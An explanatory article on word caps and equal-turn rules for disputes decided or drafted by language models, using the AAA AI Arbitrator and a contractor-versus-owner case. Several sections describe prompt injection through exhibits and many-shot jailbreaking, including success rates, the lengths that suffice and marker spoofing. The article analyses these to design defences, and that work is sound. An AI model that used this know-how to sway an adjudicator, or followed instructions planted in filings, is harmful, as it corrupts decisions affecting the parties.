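# Length caps and equal-format rules for submissions to language-model adjudicators

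## What a language-model adjudicator reads, and why its input might be limited

A length cap limits how much a party may file in a dispute. An equal-format rule gives both parties the same number, order, kind and size of turns. Courts and arbitrators have long imposed both on people who write for human judges. These rules now also matter for language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), which have begun to summarise and analyse real disputes and draft decisions. For example, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* analyses both sides' documents and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues.

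A language-model adjudicator is a language model that decides a dispute, or drafts a decision or analysis for a human to review. Most of what it reads comes from people with a stake in the result. The operator, meaning the institution or company that runs the model, can try to control the content of that text, for instance by screening it for hidden instructions. Length caps and equal-format rules are cruder because they ignore content. The operator needs only a word count and a calendar to apply them, which makes them inexpensive and easy to check, but they don't stop a misleading submission of the permitted length.

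### How a dispute reaches the model

In the simplest arrangement, everything goes into one prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used such prompts to test 20 model configurations as judges of 15 hard appeal cases. Each prompt began by asking how a court in the relevant country should decide, then gave the facts, the central legal issue, and each side's argument in turn, and ended by asking which party should prevail. Other models had written the arguments and were told to use no more than 300 words.

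A submission is all the argument, exhibits and legal authorities that a party files for the adjudicator to weigh. The record is all the submissions in a case. If a cap limits only the argument, a party can move text into an exhibit, which the model also reads.

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of 45 studies, write any model judge as a function:

R = P<sub>θ</sub>(X<sub>n</sub>, C)

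X<sub>n</sub> stands for the n texts under evaluation, and C for the context, which includes the operator's instructions and criteria. P<sub>θ</sub> is the model with parameters θ, and R is the resulting score, ranking or choice. In a two-party dispute, the texts are the two submissions, so n is 2.

The operator's instructions and the parties' submissions are written separately, but software joins them into one sequence, and the model predicts what comes next. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a paper from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Operators mark where one message ends and another begins, but those markers are more text in the same sequence. So a sentence in an exhibit that tells the adjudicator to find for the contractor reaches the model in the same form as the operator's own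 directions. Because it is only one sentence long, it also fits under any length cap that leaves room for an argument.

Many services split the work into steps, so the step that decides may never see the parties' own words. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and Girish K., 2025) describes a system for car-insurance and domain-name disputes in which models first turn the raw dispute into a structured summary of facts, disagreements and arguments, then name the stronger party, rule on each demand and rate each argument as strong or weak. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the American Arbitration Association's tool as a "multi-agent architecture", which likewise suggests several passes over the material. Each pass still has its own single sequence of text, but a cap on filings limits what the summarising step reads and affects the deciding step only indirectly. For example, a summary might give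 one paragraph to twelve arguments from one side and one paragraph to a single argument from the other.

### Tokens, words and the context window

Models process text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows that its tokenizer can split "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens, three of them for the first word. For ordinary English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 75 words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a range of 60 to 80 words for its Gemini models. A 10,000-word submission is therefore about 13,300 tokens by OpenAI's ratio, or 12,500 to 16,700 by Google's range.

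The number of tokens per word varies by model and language, which makes it harder to choose a unit for a length cap. A cap in tokens matches what the model processes, but the same document can have a different count after the operator changes models. Parties can check a cap in words with any word processor, but long words break into several tokens, and a long unbroken string of characters can count as one word while taking up hundreds of tokens. An operator worried about deliberate abuse could publish the limit in words and also check each submission's token count.

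The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic compares it to working memory in *Context windows*, and counts the model's answer, including any reasoning before it, as part of the total. Anthropic's larger models have windows of up to 1 million tokens, roughly 750,000 English words, and its others have 200,000. Two 300-word arguments, as in Suttle and Lillis's experiment, come to about 800 tokens, less than 0.1 per cent of the largest window.

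The most obvious reason for a cap, that the record would otherwise not fit, is therefore much weaker for text than it was. It is stronger for scanned exhibits, since Anthropic also limits a single request to 600 images or PDF pages, and a building dispute can easily produce more than that. Even then, the operator has alternatives to a cap. OpenAI advises shortening oversized input, removing repetition, dividing it into parts, or summarising it first. With any of these methods, the operator's software determines what is left out. A cap leaves that choice to the party, who knows the case better but also has reasons to omit things.

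### Four things a cap might do

If most records fit, a cap needs some other justification. There are four candidates, and they call for different limits.

One reason to limit the input is to block attacks that need a lot of text. The best-known example is many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long input with examples of unwanted behaviour so that the model continues the pattern. To stop such an attack, the cap must cover all the text one party can submit, including exhibits, and must be lower than the amount the attack needs. Even a tight cap does not stop a one-sentence instruction hidden in an exhibit.

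A cap might also help the model find the relevant passage. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect it calls "context rot". When text surrounding the relevant passage causes the decline, the usual term is attention dilution. The length of the whole record matters, whoever wrote it, so a party who files a careful two pages can still lose the benefit of them if the opponent files two thousand. Each side therefore has an interest in the other side's cap.

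Length preference, a separate problem from dilution, is a judge's tendency to favour the longer of two texts regardless of quality. Experimenters have found it in model judges. It depends on the difference in length between the submissions, not on the size of the record. When two submissions run to 50,000 words each, dilution is a serious concern and length preference is not. The reverse is true when one submission has 200 words and the other has 600.

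An advocate can also gain an advantage by fitting more arguments into the same length. Suttle and Lillis counted the separate arguments in each 300-word submission. One of their four advocate models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 4.3, while the others averaged between 3.5 and 3.8. Submissions with more arguments than their opponent's won significantly more often before five of the 20 judge configurations and significantly less often before three others. The counts are unreliable (two human annotators agreed on the number in only one of 50 submissions), so the size of the effect deserves little trust. But if the difference between judges holds up, the same word limit rewards making more arguments before some models and fewer before others.

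The last aim is to save money and time. Operators pay for model use by the token, so a longer record costs more to process, especially if several steps each read it. The burden on people is probably larger. The opponent has to read and answer whatever the other side submits, and the person who checks the draft has to read it too if human review is to mean anything. An operator with only this aim could charge for extra pages and set no cap, but that would be a poor answer to the other three problems.

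### Ceilings, equal lengths and equal turns

People often speak of "equal limits" as if this were one rule. It covers at least three. A cap is a ceiling, and either party may stay well under it. Enforced equal length makes both parties file the same amount, which means that somebody pads or somebody cuts. Equal turns give each party the same number of chances to write and need not restrict length at all. The arithmetic shows how far apart they are:

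| Rule | Longest possible record | Largest possible gap between the sides |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of c words for each party | 2c | c |
| Enforced equal length, no cap | no maximum | 0 |
| Equal number of turns, no size limit | no maximum | no maximum |
| k turns each, at most t words per turn | 2kt | kt |

Requiring submissions of equal length removes any advantage a party could gain by filing more text than its opponent, but it doesn't limit how much the model has to read. A cap limits both the total and the difference in length, though it still allows a large difference. Under a 3,000-word cap, one party may file 3,000 words and the other 300. Some parties will choose to be brief. The law firm Dechert recommends clear headings and "concise position statements" to clients who use AI arbitration. If the model prefers longer submissions, that advice could hurt the client who follows it, and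 a cap would not prevent this.

Even when the parties get equal turns, one party's text has to come before the other's, because the model reads a single sequence. Suttle and Lillis took the trials that paired their strongest advocate model with their weakest and ran them again with the parties reversed. Depending on the judge, between 11% and 58% of the results changed. Part of that is the ordinary variation in a judge's answers when it repeats a case. For the steadiest judge, a Gemini 3.1 Pro configuration with a small reasoning budget, 11% of results flipped, and when the same model decided cases with no arguments, about 11% of its answers differed from its usual one, so order may have added little. For GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, the figures were 58% and 28%, and for most judges the reversal changed far more results than repetition did. An operator can run every case in both orders,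 but someone then has to decide what to do when the two answers differ.

Any rule about turns also needs a rule for dividing each party's allotment, the total length or time it receives, among those turns. Two parties with allotments of 6,000 words might each have to write two turns of 3,000, or might be free to write 1,000 words first and 5,000 in reply. A cap also needs a rule for excess text, the part of a submission beyond the limit. The operator can return the submission for shortening, cut it off at the limit, or let the model read all of it, which makes the cap advisory.

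### One invoice against twelve defects

Suppose a contractor claims payment of a $40,000 invoice. The contractor needs the contract, the invoice and proof that the work was finished. The owner refuses to pay, citing twelve separate defects, including a leaking roof joint, a cracked step and the wrong grade of timber in the porch. Each defect needs its own evidence, perhaps a clause of the specification, a photograph and a repair estimate. The owner therefore has much more to prove than the contractor, though the same sum is at stake for both.

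Suppose a contractor claims payment of one invoice, the owner alleges twelve defects, and each may submit up to 3,000 words. The contractor sets out the claim in 900. The owner has 250 words per defect, and may have to thin out the evidence on all twelve or drop the weakest few. Requiring equal length would be worse, because the contractor would have to write another 2,100 words about one invoice. In the second round, the contractor has twelve allegations to answer and needs as much room as the owner did. If the rule lets a party carry unused words forward within a total of 6,000, the contractor has 5,100 left, or 425 per defect. If it doesn't, the contractor has 250 per defect, as the owner did in the first round.

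If the length cap rises with the number of issues, parties have a reason to raise more of them. An owner who alleges many defects has more to prove and so seems to need more space, but the owner chose how many to allege. Under such a cap, an owner with three real complaints would have good reason to find nine more. Someone would then have to decide which complaints deserve the space, and a cap was attractive because nobody had to judge content.

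This example raises two separate questions. The first is whether a cap makes the model's decision harder to manipulate and the model less likely to miss the one passage that matters. The second is whether the cap treats these two parties alike. A 3,000-word limit might keep the model's reading accurate and still leave the owner's eleventh defect unproved.

For the second question, equal numbers are a weak test. The legal principle behind that question is that a decision-maker must hear both sides. Suttle and Lillis's list of what a fair hearing involves, taken from Cane's textbook *Administrative Law*, includes a reasoned decision that takes "proper account of the evidence". That right does little for an owner who had no room to file the evidence. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), it is "not enough" to calculate how much time each party had to present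 its case. It lists professional representation and a judge who manages the case fairly among the safeguards, and raises the worry that parties who understand AI will gain an unfair advantage over those who don't.

Some evidence on that worry comes from the 300-word arguments. Every advocate model had the same limit and was randomly assigned to either side of the cases, so the merits favoured none of them. Yet the strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the judge. The equal limit still left a large advantage to whoever drafted better. Each of the 15 cases, though, centred on one legal question that both sides argued, so the experiment measures the effect of unequal skill, whereas the owner's difficulty is having twelve things to prove, which better drafting would only partly solve.

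## The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, equal turns without a stated length limit

The AI Arbitrator's rules contain no word or page limit, so the owner with twelve defects could file evidence on all of them. The American Arbitration Association, the private body that runs the service, sets the order of the filings and a deadline for each. It opened the service in November 2025 for a narrow group of cases, which its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* described as documents-only construction disputes between two parties, without live witnesses or complex factual issues.

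### From filing to award

Suppose the contractor uses this service to claim the unpaid $40,000. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, the contractor files a short overview of the dispute, the sum claimed and a copy of the arbitration clause, and pays $2,500. That fee covers the association's administration and the human arbitrator's pay, and does not rise with the size of the record. The owner then has 10 business days to agree to the process, answer briefly and file any counterclaim, which costs another $2,500. Both sides must opt in, so if the owner declines, the association refunds the contractor. If the contract already provides for arbitration with the association, the case then moves to its traditional procedure.

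The main exchange follows. Each turn may contain a written statement, evidence, exhibits and legal authority, and each has its own period of 10 business days:

1. The contractor files a submission in support of the claim.
2. The owner files a submission against it, and can add a counterclaim here if it did not file one earlier.
3. The contractor replies.
4. If there is a counterclaim, the owner replies to whatever the contractor has filed against it.

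Each party may ask for one extension of five business days in each period, and the association grants longer ones only in unusual and exceptional circumstances. Four turns take up to 40 business days, or 60 if one party extends every period. The case continues if a party misses a turn, but the association closes it if the claimant never files its opening submission and there is no counterclaim.

The model starts work while the parties are still filing. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), it describes each exhibit and legal authority, and users can edit the descriptions. It also makes a checklist of possible conflicts of interest and picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster, and either party may object to the choice. It then summarizes the case, the claims, the positions and the key issues, and produces a timeline. Both parties can comment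 on these, and the arbitrator reads the comments alongside the summaries.

The parties take no part after that. According to the American Arbitration Association's product page, the model summarises the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, analyses each issue, takes the arbitrator's feedback on the analysis and drafts an award. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments. The parties do not see the issue analysis or the draft.

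### The missing fourth turn

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (November 2025), the version in force at launch, the exchange ended with the claimant's reply even if the respondent had filed a counterclaim. That order is conventional for an ordinary claim, where the claimant opens, the respondent answers, and the claimant replies. On a counterclaim, however, the respondent is also asking for money, and the rules gave it no reply to the claimant's answer. The claimant therefore had the last word on both claims, and could attach new evidence against the counterclaim that the respondent had no turn to answer.

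Rule R-6 in the February version adds the fourth turn, which makes the order on the counterclaim mirror the order on the claim:

| | November 2025 rules | February 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Order on the claim | claimant, respondent, claimant | claimant, respondent, claimant |
| Order on the counterclaim | respondent, claimant | respondent, claimant, respondent |
| Turns each, with a counterclaim | claimant 2, respondent 1 | claimant 2, respondent 2 |
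| Turns each, without a counterclaim | claimant 2, respondent 1 | claimant 2, respondent 1 |

When the American Arbitration Association announced the new reply on 16 January 2026, it gave mostly practical reasons. Replies would arrive in a consistent format that the AI could summarise, and the arbitrator would see every position. The association did not mention the claimant's last word. The cost schedule at the end of the February rules still has a footer dated 26 January, so the change may have taken effect a few weeks before the current version.

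As the bottom row of the table shows, the turns are still unequal in a case without a counterclaim. This can be defended because the claimant has to prove its case, but the defence is weaker when the owner alleges twelve defects and so also has a lot to prove. If the owner raises the defects only as reasons not to pay, the contractor can answer all twelve in its reply and the owner never gets to respond. If the owner also claims the cost of repairs, it gets a second turn, the fourth overall. Rule R-6 restricts that turn to the counterclaim, but the restriction would be hard to enforce because the same defects are at issue in both the claim and the counterclaim. The second turn costs the owner $2,500, about 6% of the disputed invoice. Some respondents will therefore have a reason to file a counterclaim they would otherwise have left out, which will lengthen the record.

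The equal periods also favour the claimant a little. A contractor can spend months assembling documents before filing, but the owner sees that evidence only when the submission arrives, and then has 10 business days to read and answer it, or 15 with an extension. That is enough time for three documents, but if the contractor files 2,000 pages, the owner has to read 200 a day and also write a response. Without a cap on size, the deadline can restrict the party reading the documents far more than the party sending documents it already has.

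### What is published about file size

Neither version of the rules limits the number of words, pages, tokens or files. The platform evidently rejects files above some size, because the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for version 1.6 of the software, dated 9 July 2026, list a fix for a misleading message that could appear after a "file-size error". The notes do not give the size. According to the notes, the upload page also now displays the maximum number of characters in a file name. The association's product page and its published answers to common questions give neither limit.

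Even a published file-size limit would be a poor substitute for a length cap. A megabyte holds about a million characters of plain text, or roughly 170,000 English words, while one good photograph of a leaking roof joint can take up several megabytes. Such a limit would restrict the owner's photographs long before it restricted anyone's written argument. A party could also split a large document into smaller files, unless the platform limits the number of files too.

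### What the service relies on in place of a cap

The main restriction is on the kind of case. In *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a presentation with recommendations for the United Nations' trade-law commission, the American Arbitration Association explained that it had chosen a narrow initial scope for "predictability and auditability". The association's *AI Arbitration Explained* (July 2026) lists complex cases, cases with several parties, large-dollar claims and cases that need a hearing as unsuitable. The platform also handles only claims for money. These conditions probably exclude most cases with very long records, but a two-party dispute over one building can still involve years of site logs, emails and change orders. The rules also set no maximum claim, so it is unclear what counts as "large-dollar".

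Rule R-10 provides for removing unsuitable cases that get through. The parties can agree to remove a case, and the association can remove one that involves more than two parties or that it decides does not fit the platform. This is more flexible than a word limit because the association can consider whether a case needs a long record. But the rule contains no criteria for what fits, and one party cannot remove a case alone. An owner who receives 2,000 pages could complain to the association, which would decide whether to remove the case.

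Rule R-6(c) confines the AI and the human arbitrator to the position, argument and evidence in the parties' submissions, so whatever a party leaves out cannot count in its favour. The rule does not limit what a party may include. The brief response that the owner files at the start becomes part of its submission only if the owner selects it for inclusion. An owner who lists the defects in that response and then misses the submission deadline may find that nothing it wrote counts. The association also trained the model on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, according to the National Law Review, so the submissions are not the only influence on it.

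The nearest equivalent to a length cap is the summary stage. The model reduces each document to a description, then reduces the whole case to a few summaries and a list of issues, so the arbitrator starts from a short text however much the parties file. The software chooses what to leave out, but each party then checks the result. The owner can file every photograph and repair estimate without having to drop the weaker defects, and the originals stay in the record. The later steps seem to use the originals too, because the July release notes list a fix for supporting documents that the system could not always retrieve. It is unclear from the notes how much of each original the model rereads when it analyses an issue.

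The summary stage also shifts work to the parties. At three documents per defect, the owner has 36 descriptions to check and the contractor has three, which is a mild reason to file less. This burden is fairer than a cap in one respect, because the party that files the documents checks their descriptions, but the other side still has to read the documents themselves.

Even with these measures, a party can still work out in advance how much text serves it best. Quinn Emanuel's law firm report *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) describes the association's Resolution Simulator, which uses the same analytical reasoning as the AI Arbitrator to produce a non-binding outcome from one party's submission alone. A party could run a short and a long version of its statement through the simulator and file whichever did better. With a cap, it could still test its wording, but only up to the permitted length.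 The simulator does not use the opponent's actual submission, so its result is at best a rough guide to the real case.

### If the summary drops a defect

Suppose the model's case summary lists eleven defects and leaves out the cracked step. The owner can point this out in the feedback stage, and the comment goes to the arbitrator. After the award, either party has 10 business days to request a correction, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors, so the arbitrator cannot reopen the decision over an omission in the summary. The feedback stage is therefore the owner's last chance to raise the omission. Oddly, the rules do not fix its length.

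If the AI drops the cracked step later, in the issue analysis or the draft award, the owner cannot object because the owner sees neither document. The arbitrator has to catch the omission, and the American Arbitration Association makes the arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting the AI's errors before the award goes out. To find an omission, the arbitrator has to compare the draft with the submissions and not just with the summary. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, a lawyer's commentary on the first version of the service, points out that the association had published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator would review the submissions or the award.

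The fee and the timetable both give the arbitrator reason to review lightly. The arbitrator's pay comes out of a flat $2,500, or $5,000 with a counterclaim, whether the record is 50 pages or 5,000. After the feedback deadline, the arbitrator has five business days to study the comments, correct the issue analysis and finish the award. The arbitrator can do some of the reading earlier, because the appointment comes before the case summary. Still, a long record makes it more tempting to trust the summary, and the model is also more likely to have missed something in it, as a later section discusses. In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, Omer Er, a partner at the law firm Michelman & Robinson, argues that the human must actively edit the AI's reasoning and not be a "passive endorser". He also expects losing parties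 to challenge awards in court on the ground that the arbitrator improperly delegated the decision.

The parties' own checks help, but two parties with the same chance to comment on a summary can differ greatly in their ability to notice its mistakes. Each side will look for mistakes that hurt it and has little reason to report one in its favour, so if the summary exaggerates the damage to the porch, the contractor has to catch it. A missing legal argument is harder to spot than a missing photograph, especially without a lawyer. Smaller companies and people who represent themselves account for nearly 40% of the American Arbitration Association's commercial and construction cases, according to its *Faster. Better. Smarter*.

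The July release notes show how these failures can look in practice. Among the known problems still open at the time were these:

- The page of case highlights may wrongly indicate that the claimant filed no position statement.
- The case summary may not appear after the parties have submitted documents.
- The analysis of the key issues may fail to generate.

The first problem affects only claimants and would be the most serious if nobody noticed, because the claimant's whole argument would appear to be missing. An alert claimant, or an arbitrator who opens the file, would catch it. Only the arbitrator could report the missing analysis, because parties do not see the screen where it should appear. The association asks users who encounter any of the three problems to contact it, so that it can confirm that the arbitrator has all the relevant information.

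The same notes list errors that the association had already fixed. The system could determine an award from an incomplete issue analysis, the arbitrator could move on to the amounts before giving the required feedback on the key issues, and the assistant that answers questions about documents could give the same answer for different documents. The notes do not give the frequency of these errors, specify whether they affected a real dispute, or link them to long files. These are ordinary software bugs that a length cap would probably not have prevented, but they weaken the case for relying on summaries instead of a cap, because summaries can replace a cap only if they exist and the arbitrator can see them.

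### Commercial cases, and how many awards

On 17 July 2026, the American Arbitration Association still described the service as open only to construction cases. It now also lists two-party, documents-only commercial cases, so the expansion appears to have come after that date. Commercial disputes are a much broader category, from unpaid consulting bills to failed software projects, and their records can be of almost any length. In January the association wrote that the AI Arbitrator would expand to the full range of disputes, including complex cases that need specially designed procedures. As the scope widens, the association will have to rely less on the type of case to keep records short and more on the summaries and Rule R-10.

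As of March 2026 the AI arbitrator had not issued any awards, according to Quinn Emanuel, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The association's product page and July release notes give no count. The notes do describe bugs in final awards, such as parties' names that did not match those elsewhere in the case, so the system may have produced some awards by then, though these could have been tests.

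The association advertises savings of 20–25% in time and 35–45% in cost, but it quoted nearly the same figures in October 2025, before the service opened, and attributed them to early testing. According to its February presentation, it also tested the tool against completed cases before launch, using human performance as the benchmark. That is a sensible way to check accuracy on typical disputes, but the parties to those cases presumably wrote for a human arbitrator and had no reason to file more than a person would read. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how the tool would handle a party who deliberately submits an excessive amount of material.

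## Many-shot jailbreaking and how much protection a word limit gives

The AI Arbitrator's rules let a party file as much text as it likes, and some attacks on language models depend on long inputs. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. Many-shot jailbreaking does this with a long series of examples. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely would be to limit the context window, but the company preferred other remedies because a shorter window would also keep honest users from submitting long inputs. A length cap on submissions works the same way, and it restricts honest parties too.

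### How success grows with the number of examples

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) ran most of the experiments in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* on Anthropic's Claude 2.0. They report that the attack does not work with 5 examples and works consistently with 256, on tasks that range from insulting the user to giving violent and deceitful answers. Their detailed figures are less clear-cut. With 4 examples, fewer than 1 in 200 harmful requests succeeded in any category. With 32, between 4% and 18% did. With 205, the most in their table, the rate ranged from 39% for violent or hateful content to 73% for deception. The model was much easier to get to insult the user, with the success rate passing 50% at about 8 examples.

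The researchers also measured the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer, which shows changes too small to appear in a success rate. They found that it follows a power law:

−E[log P(harmful response | n examples)] = C n<sup>−α</sup> + K

The left side is the average negative log-probability of the harmful answer after n examples. It is large when the model would almost never give that answer and zero when the model is certain to give it. C sets the height at which the curve starts, so a model that resists strongly after only a few examples has a large C. The exponent α sets how quickly more examples reduce that resistance, and K is the resistance that remains however many examples the attacker adds.

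If K is zero and α is 0.25 (a value chosen only for illustration), sixteen times as many examples would halve the left side. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve is a straight line that falls with slope α from a height set by C, which the researchers call the intercept. Because the line has no sudden drop, a length cap can't stop the attack at some safe number of examples. It can only hold the attacker to a higher point on the line.

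The same cap does not protect every model equally. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models generally needed fewer examples, so upgrading to a larger model could make an adequate cap too loose. Combining the examples with another known jailbreak also cut the number needed. The examples could be on different subjects from the final request if they were varied enough. About 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B adopt a malign personality when answering yes-or-no questions. Some of the team repeated the work with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, where 128 examples succeeded on 31% of requests to Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best competing attack.

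The suggested cause is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. For example, a model that reads a few English words with their French translations will translate the next word. Anil and colleagues tested the model behind Claude 2.0, before its safety training, on six question sets unrelated to harm, and its performance improved along the same kind of power law as the number of examples grew.

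They also showed mathematically why such a law might arise. In their simplified model, one component reads every example and averages what it takes from each. An average over more examples strays less from its long-run value, so the expected success rate approaches a limit, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They left it to others to check whether real models work this way. If so, defensive training that stops a model from learning bad patterns might also stop it from learning useful ones.

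### Long inputs without harmful examples

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that an attack's success depended mainly on the length of the input and much less on the number of examples. They tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, mostly on the open-weight models Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. To separate the effects of length and number, they filled the same space with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. They used 50 clearly harmful requests and ran each experiment five times with the examples in a different order.

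The content also mattered less than expected. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. One example repeated many times also worked about as well, as did meaningless dummy text. An operator that screens submissions for harmful content would therefore find nothing to remove in these cases.

These results apply to disputes only with a large qualification, because the prompts in these tests also opened with an instruction written to undermine the model's safeguards. When Kim and colleagues opened with a harmless instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the input came close to its maximum of nearly 100,000 words. In an adjudication, the operator writes the opening instruction, so a party would have to slip a hostile instruction into its submission, and the model would have to follow it. Screening submissions for instructions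 would therefore remove much of the danger from filler text.

With a hostile instruction in place, attack success reached a first peak at 512 to 1,024 tokens of questions and answers (roughly 400 to 800 words), then fell, and rose again near the maximum length. With continuous prose, the first peak came at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 to 12,000 words). An attacker who knows about the peak can stop writing there. A 1,000-word cap would still allow the question-and-answer peak, and a 13,000-word cap would also allow the prose peak.

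The rise and fall does not fit a simple power law. Kim and colleagues also found no consistent advantage in varied topics, which Anil and colleagues had found important. Kim's team suggests that the source of the examples may explain the difference. They took theirs from public collections, whereas Anil's team had a model without safety training write new ones. If novelty matters, the attack takes more work than it seems to, though a party with a suitable model could do that work in an afternoon.

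### How many examples fit under a cap

The number of examples that fit under a cap depends on their length. Anil and colleagues' longest attacks on harmful requests came to nearly 70,000 tokens. If those were the runs with 205 examples, each example took about 340 tokens, or 255 words. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) put 256 much shorter examples at about 32,000 tokens, or 125 each. The table uses both sizes and counts 100 tokens as 75 words. Its success rates are Anil and colleagues' figures for deception on Claude 2.0, at the measured numbers of examples just below and just above the number that fits.

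| Length cap | Tokens | Examples of 340 tokens | Success rate | Examples of 125 tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words | 1,333 | 3 | under 1% | 10 | 1–6% |
| 5,000 words | 6,667 | 19 | 6–18% | 53 | 18–37% |
| 13,000 words | 17,333 | 50 | 18–37% | 138 | 51–73% |

Only the 1,000-word cap keeps the attack success rate low at both example sizes. Under a 13,000-word cap, about the length of a brief in a United States federal appeal, the attacker would have between a one-in-five and a three-in-four chance of success. The columns for short examples may overstate the danger, because the success rates were probably measured with longer ones. If total length matters more than the number of examples, as Kim and colleagues found, an attacker gains little by splitting the text into shorter examples, and the 340-token columns are the better guide. Deception also had the highest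 success rate of any category at 205 examples. For violent content, 50 examples would succeed 4–14% of the time.

A cap of 1,000 words is also very tight for the parties. The owner with twelve defects to cover would have about 83 words for each, which is hardly enough to describe a leaking roof joint and give the repair cost.

Leaving exhibits out of the cap makes the problem worse. The full attack with 205 examples takes about 52,500 words, four times the length of the 13,000-word brief. An owner who files three documents for each defect would reach that total if the 36 documents averaged about 1,460 words, an ordinary length for specifications, inspection reports and email chains. A cap that includes exhibits and is low enough to stop the attack would therefore also keep out the honest owner's evidence. The cap must also apply to a party's total across all turns, or the attacker can split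 the examples between the first submission and the reply.

Operators could avoid this by limiting what the model reads at a time. If the model describes each exhibit separately, and the final decision is based only on those descriptions, examples spread over 36 files never appear together. A single long exhibit could still carry the attack, so the operator would need to limit the length of each file or divide long files before the model reads them. This restricts the parties less than a cap on the total would. It works only if the descriptions are ordinary summaries that do not reproduce the pattern, which none of these experiments tested.

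Some attacks on models, including model judges, need only a few words, so no cap reaches them.

The experiments also counted answers that safety training teaches a model to refuse, which are different from biased verdicts. No developer trains a model to refuse to find for a contractor, so the model would resist one-sided examples less, and fewer might be enough. The quick success with insults is some evidence for this, if the reason is that training makes models resist rudeness less firmly than violence. But the facts and the law also push the model towards an answer in a dispute, and a one-sided pattern would have to outweigh them. The success rates in the table therefore give a rough idea of how the risk grows with the number of examples, but a poor estimate of its size in an arbitration.

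### Defences that leave the parties' limits alone

An operator can also make the model harder to attack, most obviously by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on selected examples. Anil and colleagues trained models to respond harmlessly to attacks of up to ten examples, then tested them with up to thirty. The training raised the intercept (C in the formula) and left the slope (α) almost unchanged. Anthropic concluded that this kind of training "merely delayed" the jailbreak, because harmful answers still appeared once the prompt contained enough examples.

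A delay is worth more when there is also a cap. Let L be the value of the left side of the formula at which the model starts to give harmful answers. With K at zero, the attacker needs

n = (C / L)<sup>1/α</sup>

examples. With α again at 0.25, training that doubles C multiplies the number by sixteen, so an attack that needed 50 examples would need 800. At 340 tokens each, that is about 204,000 words, far over any cap that a court would call generous. Anil and colleagues accept that raising the intercept might be enough for models with a bounded context. Their worry is that another jailbreak, used together with the examples, lowers the intercept again. In the same illustration, halving C would bring the number back from 800 to 50. A careful operator would therefore set the cap well below the length at which the plain attack begins to work.

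Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result from fine-tuning than the earlier study. They trained Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks with as many as 65 examples. The slope flattened, and on some tests it disappeared. The untrained model was highly vulnerable to attacks with 48 examples, which almost never worked on the trained model. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests. On one set of harmful questions, they projected that it would start to fail at about 256 examples, or 24,000 words, nearly twice the length of a 13,000-word brief. That projection goes far beyond the data, since the tests stopped at 48 examples. The slope may also stay flat only for attacks of similar length to those used in training, which could explain why the earlier study, which trained on at most ten examples, got a different result.

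They also tested removing the markers that separate messages, a measure that suits a dispute service well. An attacker can copy these markers to make invented answers look like the model's own, but an operator can strip them from whatever the parties file. The attacker can still substitute imitation markers, but when limited to those, the 48-example attack failed on three of four test sets, even without extra training. Stripping the markers takes no words away from either party, and an honest construction document would hardly ever contain them.

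The largest improvement came when Anil and colleagues placed a written warning before and after the attacker's text, which cut the success rate of attacks with 205 examples from 61% to 2%. Putting 20 refused requests in front of the attack lowered the rate only to 54%. Anthropic's summary groups the warning with techniques that classify and modify prompts, but the warning involves no classification. The study's main text gives 61% as the rate for the deception category, while an appendix describes 256 questions drawn from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, since the rates for the four categories at 205 examples average 59%.

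The warning told the model that a question might be a trick and that it was free to refuse. Refusing works as a defence for a chatbot, but an adjudicator that refuses to decide has failed. An operator would need different wording, perhaps a reminder that the parties wrote the text in between and that the model must decide on the evidence. The effect of such a reminder is unknown. Even for chatbots, Anil and colleagues left the warning's effect on ordinary answers for later work. Too strong a warning might bias the model against an honest party whose submission has to be long and repetitive, such as a list of twelve defects.

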